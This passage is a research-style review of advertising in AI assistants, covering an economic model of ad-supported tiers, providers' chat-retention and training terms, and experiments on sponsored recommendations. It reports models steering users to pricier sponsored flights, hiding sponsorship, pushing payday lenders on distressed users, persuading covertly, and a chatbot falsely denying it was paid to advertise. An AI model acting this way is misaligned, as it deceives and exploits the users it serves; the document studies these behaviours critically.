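It is negative for everyone below 0.5, so without ads the company offers them nothing useful. Ad revenue can make serving some of them profitable. The ads also make cheap plans less attractive to people on expensive ones, so the company doesn't have to cut its top prices as much.

#### Wider access, but losses for other users

The results below are calculated from Ji and colleagues' formulas for one of the cases they illustrate (λ = 0.2, δ = 0.6, r = 0.15) and multiplied by 100. Useful quality is the quality that remains after accounting for the harm from ads.

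| User's θ | Ads, from 0 to 100 | Useful quality without → with ads | Price without → with ads | Net benefit without → with ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 0 → 4.8 | 0 → 1.6 | 0 → 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 20 → 11.2 | 11 → 4.8 | 1.0 → 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 71 | 50 → 24.5 | 31.3 → 14.1 | 6.3 → 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 80 → 80 | 56 → 59.8 | 16 → 12.3 |

The user at 0.4 gets useful service for the first time. The user at 0.9 sees no ads and gets the same answers as before, but pays about 7% more because the lower-tier plans she could switch to are now worse.

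About 42% of users gain in this example, 33% lose, and the remaining 25% get nothing useful in either case. The gains are small, and users on the ad-free plans alone lose more than twice as much as all the winners gain. The company's profit rises enough to make the total effect positive.

#### A moderate limit on ads

Ji and colleagues then ask what happens if a regulator limits advertising and the company redesigns its plans in response. In their main example, consumers' total benefit is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a complete ban, and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum. The cap makes cheap plans more useful but leaves enough ad revenue to pay for them. The improved plans also give premium users a better alternative, which limits what the company can charge them.

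A stricter cap can be worse than a ban, because it removes most of the ad-funded service while keeping some of the damage from ads. The example also assumes that maximum advertising destroys 90% of an answer's value, which seems far too high for a labelled ad card below the answer. When some users get no useful service even with ads, as in the table, a slight limit on ads reduces consumers' total benefit. The result shows that a moderate cap can be the best policy, but not that it usually is.

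#### Cheaper computing

When computing becomes cheaper, the company in the model improves its answers and shows users the same number of ads or fewer. In the table's example, halving the cost of computing raises the share of users on ad-free plans from 15% to 22% and leaves no user worse off.

Total ad revenue can still rise. Users who see the maximum number of ads get better answers, which Ji and colleagues assume makes those ads more valuable. They also tried a version of the model in which this effect weakens as quality improves. In that version, halving the cost of computing raised ad revenue by about 3.6%, even though no user saw more ads. The increase depends on how quickly the effect weakens, so it isn't guaranteed. But because it is possible, a fall in the number of ads would not show that a provider depends less on them.

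### Testing the assumptions

The model's biggest simplification is to assume a monopoly, so a user who dislikes every plan can only leave and get nothing. A real user could switch to Google's Gemini app, which has carried no ads, or the free version of Claude. In the model, the company can raise its ad-free price because its own cheaper plans have become worse, and a good rival plan would limit that increase. Ji and colleagues checked a simple form of competition and found that prices still moved in opposite directions for users with some ads and users with none, but their check does not determine how competing companies would set their prices. The losses for premium users are therefore less certain than the wider access, especially where switching is easy. If an assistant's memory makes people reluctant to leave, the monopoly assumption becomes more realistic.

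The effect of better answers on ad revenue is also an assumption. It is plausible because Google and Microsoft use the content of conversations to match ads, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that existing studies do not measure it. They cite some evidence for the damage from ads, though it consists of stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than changes in behavior. In a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27% said that ads would make them less willing to use personalization.

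The model also compares ads with a subscription business that can cover its fixed costs. If a company could not survive on subscriptions, premium users might have no service without ads, and paying 7% more would look like a better deal.

The model does not include a user's history, but a better profile could affect its results in two ways. If it made every ad more valuable regardless of the answer's quality, r would rise. The company would then offer worse service on plans with ads and charge more for ad-free plans. If it made good answers more valuable to advertisers, λ would rise, and the company could afford to serve more people who pay little. The same inference about a user's income could do both, so the model does not show whether profiling helps users overall.

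OpenAI launched ads gradually from country to country, so researchers could test some of this by checking whether the price of ad-free plans rose, or the limits on cheaper ones changed, in the countries that got ads first. They would have to account for new models and changes in rivals' prices during the same months.

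## How long providers keep chats and why

A provider can profile a user only from chats it still has or from facts it has already extracted from those chats. Its retention terms therefore limit how much of a user's history it can profit from.

Most providers keep an ordinary chat until the user deletes it. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* both say the company will remove a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions. The *Terms of Service* of SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence, formerly xAI), which cover Grok, say deletion may take up to 30 days. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says chats are deleted automatically after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit.

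Meta doesn't specify how long it keeps chats. Its privacy policy, as copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lets it decide how long it needs information "on a case-by-case basis". Microsoft stores chats in its older Copilot app for 18 months by default. It released an updated app in August 2026, but its privacy page for that version doesn't specify a period.

| Provider and date of terms | Chats the user does not delete | After the user deletes a chat | What the provider may keep longer | Training on consumer chats |
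|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 18, 2026 | No limit | Up to 30 days | De-identified training data; data needed for security or legal reasons | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Anthropic, undated | No limit stated | Up to 30 days | Training data, 5 years; flagged chats, 2 years; feedback, 5 years | If the user allows it |
| Google, May 5, 2026 | 18 months | No period in the notice | Chats seen by human reviewers, 3 years | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on |
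| Meta, undated | Case by case | No fixed period | Some information, for "specific reasons" | Yes |
| Microsoft, new app, August 2026 | No period on the privacy page | No period on the privacy page | No period on the privacy page | Not for foundation models |
| SpaceXSI, October 27, 2026 | No limit | Up to 30 days | Data the law requires it to keep | Logged-in users choose |

The "no limit" for Grok comes from an older page, where xAI (2025) told users they could keep chats in their accounts for as long as they wanted. Where the law permits, people who use Grok without logging in cannot choose whether their chats are used for training. All users also grant SpaceXSI an "irrevocable, perpetual" right to use what they type, for any purpose. This license puts few contractual limits on what the company may do with any chats it still has, though it does not require the company to keep them.

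### Memory, advertising data and business accounts

Saved memories, advertising data and business accounts have their own terms.

| Provider | Memory | Advertising | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days after the user clears the data | No training by default; Enterprise customers can set a limit of 90 days or more |
| Anthropic | No separate period on its retention page | No ads | No training without permission; at least 30 days by default for the most capable models |
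| Google | Saved instructions stay until the user deletes them | Does not use Gemini chats for ads | Work and school accounts may have different terms |
| Meta | Recent chats can bring back a deleted detail | Uses chats to choose ads | May improve its AI with messages people send to businesses that use it |
| Microsoft | Until the user deletes it | Personalized ads may use chats and memories | Separate terms for work accounts |
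| SpaceXSI | Can draw on the user's X account, with permission | Said in 2025 that it did not share data for advertising | Said in 2025 that it did not train on business content |

According to its help page, OpenAI keeps ad data for up to 30 days after a user deletes it. The page gives no limit for data that users never delete, so PPC Land's (2026) report that OpenAI keeps ad data for up to 30 days is easy to misread. OpenAI's privacy policy also gives no specific period for keeping the purchase records it receives from advertisers.

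Turning memory off in Microsoft's older Copilot app also deleted the assistant's memories, but in the new app they stay until the user deletes them separately. Meta warns that its assistant may still mention a deleted detail if the user has recently chatted about it. Ohrimenko could not make Copilot forget a fact for the same reason.

A user cannot control what others have typed about her by deleting her own chats. Naidu (2025) reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's revised policy covers information about a user that other people give to Meta's AI, including messages she sent them. If Ben pastes Alice's messages into Meta AI to ask for advice, Meta can keep them even if Alice has never used Meta AI.

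Business customers get more control, but their chats are not always deleted sooner. OpenAI says ChatGPT Enterprise also saves chats indefinitely by default, and warns customers that a shorter period leaves the assistant with fewer past chats to draw on. For companies that build on Anthropic's models through its API, Anthropic says it automatically deletes chats within 30 days, with exceptions for enforcing its rules and complying with the law.

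### Copies that outlast the chat

Anthropic made the largest recent change to a consumer retention period. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) extended retention to five years for users of its free and individual paid plans who agreed to let the company train on their chats. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to accept the new terms. After that date, they had to choose whether to allow training before they could keep using Claude. The change covered only new and resumed chats, and excluded business, government and education customers.

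Anthropic said the data would improve Claude's coding and reasoning and help it detect scams and abuse. News reports at the time showed that the training switch in the pop-up was on by default, so a user who pressed "Accept" without changing it agreed to both training and the longer retention period.

In the announcement, Anthropic promised users who refused the "existing 30-day data retention period". According to Anthropic's current page, the 30 days start when the user deletes a chat, not when the chat takes place. The five-year period applies to de-identified copies in Anthropic's training systems. Anthropic will not use a deleted chat to train future models, but deletion doesn't affect models already trained or training runs in progress.

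Under its 2024 terms, Anthropic kept feedback, such as a thumbs-down and the data submitted with it, for ten years, but it now keeps feedback for five. It keeps chats that its systems flag as violations for up to two years and the scores those systems assign for up to seven, so it may still have a score five years after deleting the chat.

When human reviewers have seen a Gemini chat, Google disconnects it from the user's account and keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original or has set chats to delete automatically after three months. The reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. If a user turns off "Keep Activity", Google keeps future chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them, unless the user sends feedback. The user also loses some features, such as having Gemini look things up in Gmail.

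According to OpenAI's retention page, the company does not have to erase a deleted chat within 30 days if it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account. De-identification removes details such as names, but the remaining text may still be enough to identify the writer, as when reporters identified Thelma Arnold from AOL's search logs.

### Training by default

The Stanford study *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats in training.

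King and colleagues also found that the policies often left out essential information about the companies' practices. Because the study relied on published documents, it could show what companies allowed themselves to do but not what they did. A company might reserve the right to train on health conversations but filter them out, or claim to filter them and do it badly.

Part of the finding is already out of date. Microsoft says it does not train foundation models, the large general models behind an assistant, on prompts, responses or files from the new Copilot app. It still trains on chats from the older app unless the user opts out. Microsoft may use chat history and saved memories from the new app to personalize ads, so it still has a reason to keep those chats. Anthropic has given up ads but still trains on chats.

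### When a company gains from keeping a log

A company that cares only about profit keeps a log as long as

value for training + memory + ads + safety monitoring > cost of storage + breaches + lawsuits + regulators

Each amount is an expected value. A 1% chance of losing $10 million, for example, counts as a cost of $100,000.

Suppose a provider has one month of chats from a million users and decides at the start of each later month whether to keep them for another. **All the numbers in this example are invented.**

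| Reason to keep the chats | Value in the first month | Reason to delete them | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $40,000 | Breach: 0.1% chance of losing $10 million | $10,000 |
| Training | $30,000 | Lawsuits and regulators: 0.05% chance of losing $5 million | $2,500 |
| Ads | $20,000 | Storage: 1,000 gigabytes at 2 cents each | $20 |
| Safety monitoring | $10,000 | | |
| **Total** | **$100,000** | **Total** | **$12,520** |

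Storage hardly matters because text takes up so little space. Suppose the value of the chats halves every six months, as users' circumstances change and newer chats replace older ones, while the costs stay the same. After t months, keeping the chats for another month is worth

$100,000 × 0.5^(t/6)

After 18 months the value has halved three times, to $12,500. This is just below the cost, so the provider deletes the chats. Changing one assumption at a time gives different periods:

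| Change | Provider deletes after about |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| The provider carries no ads | 16 months |
| Users do not allow training | 15 months |
| Lawsuits and regulators cost $40,000 a month | 6 months |
| The provider must also pay for $30 million of harm to users in a breach | 7 months |

With these numbers, giving up ads shortens retention by only two months, because the log is still useful for memory, training and safety monitoring. A provider that earned most of its money from personalized ads would shorten retention much more if it gave them up.

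The last row shows a harm that the company would otherwise ignore. If a breach reveals an affair or an illness, users bear much of the damage, and a provider that doesn't have to compensate them has less reason to delete their chats. The provider also ignores some benefits of keeping chats, since users may value being able to reread an old chat more than they would pay for it.

The value of a log may also stop falling. If it leveled off at $15,000 a month, the provider would never delete the chats. This could explain why several companies set no limit on how long they keep ordinary chats, although they can also say that users expect their history to still be there. De-identification lowers the expected cost of a breach or lawsuit while leaving most of the value for training, so a company can profit from keeping de-identified copies much longer, as Anthropic does.

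### Safety monitoring and customers who can refuse

Anthropic has also lengthened retention, at some disadvantage to itself. With Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days, even for businesses that had agreements under which it kept nothing. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse can be seen only across many requests. An attacker can split the work between sessions and accounts so that no single request looks dangerous.

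Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic said its policy of requiring data logs would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. A week later OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related chats and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the text of the chats. The customer can store the data itself or let OpenAI store it under encryption keys the customer controls.

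Anthropic then announced a similar system. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company worked with more than 100 customers, including large banks with strict rules on who may see their data. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, and Anthropic's automated checks send warnings directly to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use some of the newest models without retention.

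Large customers could threaten to switch providers if their chats were kept, so both companies looked for ways to monitor misuse without holding the data themselves. Neither has offered the same arrangement to individual users. OpenAI's zero-retention controls exclude its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. A consumer version would also be harder to build, because a bank's own security team can review a warning, but a person planning an attack from a personal account cannot be trusted to report it.

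### When the costs become real

Grok's provider ran into one of these problems in July 2026, when a security researcher found that its coding assistant, Grok Build, was uploading whole collections of customers' code. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The uploads could include passwords and keys to other systems. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then, but customers had no clear way to verify the deletion. Customers whose passwords were uploaded might still have to change them.

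#### The New York Times and OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had used its articles without permission to train models. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their work. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete those chats.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to erase. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most companies using OpenAI's programming interface. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or business customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it had no logs from the zero-retention customers to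 preserve.

OpenAI called the order an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users, and appealed. It kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. Users were angry to learn that deleted chats still existed. VentureBeat quoted the software engineer Simon Willison, who warned that paying customers might move to other providers.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025. The company continued to store some data dating from April to September of that year, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

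The publishers also asked to examine a sample of 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only relevant chats, but on November 7, 2025 Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million after de-identifying them. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. The sample came from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order.

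OpenAI's ordinary retention gave the publishers these 20 million chats, although the preservation order drew more public anger. OpenAI had kept the chats because its terms set no time limit on those that users leave in their accounts. A company cannot avoid this by deleting evidence after it is sued, but it can keep less in the first place. The case has not led OpenAI to do so. It has resumed deleting chats within 30 days of a user's request, and it still keeps the rest indefinitely.

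### The search engines' retreat

Search engines once shortened their retention periods under pressure from regulators. Before 2007, Google kept its search logs indefinitely. In March of that year, it announced that it would anonymize them after 18 to 24 months. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities, asked Google to justify that period, and in June Google settled on 18 months. Microsoft chose 18 months in July, and Yahoo chose 13.

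In April 2008 the regulators' Working Party concluded that search engines had not shown a need to keep personal data for longer than six months, since European law allows storage only as long as a purpose requires it. Google reduced its retention period to nine months that September. In December Yahoo cut its period to 90 days for most of its log data, and Microsoft offered to adopt six months if its rivals did the same. Microsoft adopted six months on its own in January 2010.

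The companies did not all mean the same thing by these numbers. Google removed only the last part of a user's internet address after nine months, and it kept cookie numbers, which can link searches from the same browser, for 18 months. Microsoft deleted the whole address after six months but also kept some identifiers for 18 months. The Working Party told all three companies in May 2010 that they still fell short of the law.

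Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, used changes in how long search engines kept logs to test whether shorter retention made search less accurate, and found little evidence that it did. They judged accuracy from users' behavior, so they could have missed small losses. The study also doesn't show how much old chats are worth to an assistant, which may use a conversation from last year to answer the same person today.

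Only some of the shorter retention periods lasted. In 2011 Yahoo went back to keeping search logs for 18 months, saying it needed the data to offer more personalized services. Google kept its 9- and 18-month periods for advertising logs. But the companies had competed over server logs, and Google also saved signed-in users' searches in their accounts with no automatic limit. It didn't make deletion after 18 months the default for new accounts until 2020. Chatbot histories are also account records, and Gemini now has the same 18-month default.

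## Whether sponsorship changes what assistants recommend

A provider could use someone's chats to choose ads and also to shape the assistant's advice. A sponsored recommendation is harder to spot than a labelled ad because it reads like the rest of the answer. When Qiu and Mei examined companies' documents in May 2026, they found none that disclosed inserting paid content into the text of an assistant's answers. Researchers have therefore built their own assistants with sponsors and measured what the assistants recommend and what people then choose.

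### A sponsored flight at nearly twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, as booking assistants for a travel company. The company earned an extra commission on tickets from certain airlines and suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritize those airlines. It made the suggestion in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes and users normally don't see.

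A user then asked for a flight on a fixed route and date. The model could recommend a sponsored flight or a much cheaper unsponsored one. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, Qwen3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Two other wordings of the suggestion produced similar results.

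This was the first of seven conflicts of interest that Wu and colleagues studied.

| Situation | What would favor the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar products, one sponsored and expensive | Recommending the expensive one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to buy from a company that is not a sponsor | Bringing up a sponsored alternative | Every model did so at least sometimes, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did |
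| The user wants to compare the two | Lies or flattering language about the sponsored product | No false facts; Grok 4.1 Fast was more positive about the sponsored flight about 95% of the time |
| The recommendation is sponsored | Not telling the user | Models hid the sponsorship 65% of the time on average |
| The sponsored product has a drawback, here its price | Leaving the drawback out | Models hid the price 21% of the time on average |
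| The user asks a math question that the model can solve | Recommending a paid study service | 47% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 25% for Claude Opus 4.5, never for GPT-5.1 |
| The user is in financial distress | Recommending a payday lender, which charges very high interest | Over 60% for every model tested except Claude Opus 4.5, at 0–1% |

A model that did well in one situation could do badly in another. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the payday lenders, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it hid the sponsorship about 98% of the time. GPT-5.1 solved the math problem without advertising anything, but it recommended the lenders in most trials, even though the instructions were to promote them only when necessary for the user's benefit.

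When instructed to act only in the customer's interest, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials. A travel company that wanted to protect its customers would have to test the instruction on the model it planned to use.

### Users who seemed rich

The users didn't state how well off they were, but their messages contained details, such as an occupation, from which a model could infer it. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed rich and 48.6% of users who seemed poor, so users who seemed rich got worse advice because of what the models inferred. The gap between the two groups was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 but only 2 for Claude Opus 4.5.

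Letting the models reason before answering widened the gap by raising the rate for users who seemed rich by 17.5 points. The rate for users who seemed poor fell by 9 points, but this drop was not statistically significant.

Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random, so paying more for a sponsored flight did not generally mean flying with a better airline. This answers an objection from the travel blog View from the Wing, which argues in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that a richer traveler might happily pay more for a better airline. The extra cost does hurt a rich traveler less, but she would still have been better off with the cheaper flight.

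The models still recommended the expensive ticket 21.4% of the time on average when the user had only enough money for the cheaper one, and 31.5% of the time when the user could afford neither.

The models treated people differently based on a clue in the user's current message, so a limit on retention would not have prevented this. But an assistant with memory could do the same to a user who mentioned her job months ago and now asks only for a flight.

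### Repeating the test

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with rates from 17% to 81%. The OpenAI models averaged 53%. All ten open models recommended it more often to users who seemed rich, but the difference was statistically significant for only three of them.

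In a separate test, the researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo how much money the user had and what commission the company would earn. The table shows how often it recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by no more than 5 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The model mostly followed the suggestion to favor sponsors unless the user was short of money, and was evidently not calculating how to earn the most for the company.

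The sponsored flights in this version cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others $500 to $700, a difference of $750 between the midpoints. If users followed the advice, the 15.5-point gap that Wu and colleagues found would mean that those who seemed rich paid about $116 more per booking, on average, than those who seemed poor.

#### How reliable are the percentages?

Both teams used a language model to classify many of the answers, and the results depend on which model did the classifying. For the same 1,000 replies, Maier and colleagues got a sponsored rate of 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with the open model gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o mini. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they asked eight models which of two ad placements people would prefer. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two options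 swapped places. The exact rates in these experiments are therefore less reliable than large differences between conditions.

Maier and colleagues counted a payday loan promotion in 958 of 1,000 answers from the open models and all 200 from the OpenAI models. They counted by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so an answer that warned against payday loans would count too. They read 30 answers and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 answers are too few to establish that.

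#### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues also tested ways users could reduce sponsored recommendations. The most effective addition to the user's message was an instruction to list every flight in a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to act only for the customer had a smaller effect, reducing its rate from 45% to 26%.

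The table may not be the main reason for the drop. Another addition gave the rule about picking the cheapest acceptable flight without asking for a table, and it brought the open models down to 2.4%. Users who can state exactly what they want seem to be well protected. Stating it is easy when the choice is between two similar flights and much harder for a novel or a laptop, and people in financial distress may not know what a better option than a payday loan would look like.

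### What people choose

A biased assistant matters only if people follow its recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. They chose one in five of the displayed books at random to be sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

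Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| How sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Top places in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First place in the chatbot's recommendations | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
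| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first in the chat raised their share of people's choices by 4.4 percentage points compared with search, which was not a statistically significant difference. Instructing the model to persuade added another 34.4 points. The influence therefore came from what the chatbot wrote about the books rather than from their placement, and all five models were similarly persuasive.

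The label lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 points, which could have been due to chance, even though participants also received a warning beforehand. Some models used the label to promote the books by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

#### Why people didn't notice

Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether the shop had steered them, and those who said yes then named the books they thought it had promoted. The detection score is the share of named books that were sponsored, with zero for those who said no.

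When the chatbot was persuading openly but without labels, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias. Those who did were quite good at identifying the promoted books, as 80.1% of the books they named, on average, were sponsored. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall score of 17.9%.

The chatbot persuaded readers partly through how it described rival books. It wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about a rival, praised it more warmly and tied it to the reader's tastes. It described rivals flatly or added warnings about them. Sponsored books sold best in conversations with many of these warnings. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control which tactics the models used, but it suggests why detection is difficult, since a reader can't easily tell a sponsor-driven warning from an honest one.

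#### Would they rather have a dollar?

Salvi and colleagues next tested whether participants valued the books they had chosen. Each could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, depending on the group, with no significant differences. (The researchers later had to pay the books' prices in cash, but participants had expected to receive the books.)

The researchers take this as evidence that participants were genuinely convinced, since people pushed into a book they didn't want would presumably have taken the dollar. But the test could easily miss a loss. The average book in the catalog cost $7.40, and about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar, so most didn't care much about any book they had picked. People who are nearly indifferent between two novels are easy to steer and lose little by it, while someone choosing a mortgage could be harder to steer and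 lose much more.

After learning which books were sponsored, participants chose between the book and the dollar again. The share who kept their book hardly changed in the search group, but it fell by 3.2 percentage points in the group where the chatbot only placed sponsored books first, and by about 5 points in the three groups where it tried to persuade them. In those three groups, roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book switched to the dollar. This reaction gives a provider some reason to avoid being caught steering people, and arguably some reason not to steer them at all.

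### Ads woven into answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot closer to a general assistant. It classified each request by topic, inferred the user's demographics, interests and personality from their messages, picked a relevant product and worked it into the answer. For example, it might include a LinkedIn link in the code when asked to build a personal website.

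In one study, 179 participants used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. GPT-4o users who received unlabelled ads found the model more helpful than those who received no ads did. About half of the people who received labelled ads didn't notice any. Once they knew about the ads, participants described them as manipulative and intrusive.

Only two people clicked on the disclosure, according to slides for the published version, *Ads That Talk Back*. Many more asked the chatbot to remove the ads. One participant asked whether someone was paying it to advertise, and the chatbot said no.

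Each of the six groups had only about 30 people. In slides about the study hosted by the US Federal Trade Commission, Holtz pointed out that such small groups make findings of no effect less convincing, and asked whether sponsored search would produce the same results. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, which partly answers that question, a chatbot that only placed products first was about as effective as search, while one that argued for them was far more effective.

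The study by Tang and colleagues also can't show how much the inferences about users helped, because every group that received ads received personalized ones. In Salvi and colleagues' data, conversations in which the model tailored its pitch to the reader ended in sponsored choices more often, but that too is only a correlation. No large experiment has yet compared the same sponsored recommendation with and without a stored profile. That comparison would best show what a provider could gain by combining its logs with sponsorship.

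### When the assistant does the shopping

Some assistants can choose and buy a product without the user comparing the options. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research that found a "Sponsored" label makes such an agent less likely to pick an item. Wadi and Ma (2026) found that this penalty weakens when the system prompt says the agent works for a booking platform. If so, a company could weaken the penalty by telling an agent that it works for the platform, without telling it to favor sponsors.

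Placement also affects what some agents choose. *PriceBench* (2026) tested how 28 models booked hotels. Five of them picked the first listing whatever it offered, so a website that controlled the order would control 88 to 100% of their bookings. The more capable models chose more consistently by price and quality. Wadi and Ma suggest in *Does Rank Still Matter* (2026) that what a listing displays may matter more than its position when an agent shops.

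### Do these results apply to ChatGPT?

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model to favor a sponsor. OpenAI says its ads never reach the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. View from the Wing argues that Wu and colleagues' test shows only that models follow instructions, not that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini steer their users.

The second half of this is right. None of the experiments looked for paid influence in a deployed assistant. Salvi and colleagues found that promotion had little effect when it stayed out of the chatbot's own words, which gives some support to OpenAI's design. However, they tested the order of recommended books, not an ad card below the answer.

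The claim that models merely follow instructions is less convincing. Wu and colleagues' prompt was a suggestion, and the five models named above followed it between 28% and 83% of the time. GPT-5.1 became more likely to recommend sponsored flights when told to serve only the customer. Training evidently affects how a model acts when two parties' interests conflict, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's. All the models they tested are at least about a year old. Larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families but worse in the Grok family, so newer models won't necessarily be safer.

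The results apply most directly to companies that build assistants on other companies' models. A travel site or online shop writes its own system prompt and may earn more from some products than others, as in Wu and colleagues' simulation. Such a site can favor sponsors even if the company that trained the model carries no advertising.

The experiments also suggest roughly how much revenue a provider like OpenAI gives up by keeping ads out of answers. If sponsors paid the same commission on every sale, the persuasive chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' shop would have earned about 2.3 times as much as the one that only placed books first (61.2 ÷ 26.8). The version that hid its intent would have earned about 1.5 times as much, and few participants would have noticed. The real multiple could be very different, but having a chatbot promote sponsors' products would be an obvious option for a provider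 under pressure to increase revenue.

Users' preferences offer some protection. Ai and colleagues collected 18,576 human judgments of the same answers with an ad in different positions. People tended to like the result less when the ad was easier to notice. Labelling the ad shifted their preference towards having it at the end of the answer, roughly where OpenAI puts its ads. A company that wanted more clicks would have a reason to place ads earlier in the answer.

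### How sponsorship could still affect the answers

Even if a provider never shows an ad to its model, commercial pressure could reach the answers in other ways.

During training, companies adjust a model by rewarding answers that score well on some measure. If purchases or ad clicks counted towards the score, the model could learn to mention products without being given any ads. Wu and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it. A company that trained only on user ratings might also reward product placement by accident, because participants in Tang and colleagues' study preferred GPT-4o's answers with unlabelled ads to its answers without ads.

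Sponsorship could change what an assistant recommends through product decisions, if a company repeatedly chooses the version of its model that brings in more revenue. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, argues that advertisers become a second customer with more money than users, so the developer starts shaping its users to suit advertisers instead of improving the tool for users.

Commissions give even a provider without ads a financial stake in what its assistant recommends. In Maier and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly responded to the commission rate, but a company could train a model to respond to it.

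A user who clicks through to one of OpenAI's Sponsored Agents knows that a business is paying for it. In the closest comparison, an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 55.5% of participants who used a labelled chatbot still chose a sponsored book.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) separated the model that asks the user a question from the one that makes the recommendation, and told only the first about the sponsor. For example, the sponsor's headphones might be more comfortable than a competing pair, but have worse sound quality, which the user cares about more. If the first model asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, she may truthfully answer "comfort". The second model then recommends the sponsor's pair without knowing that there is a sponsor.

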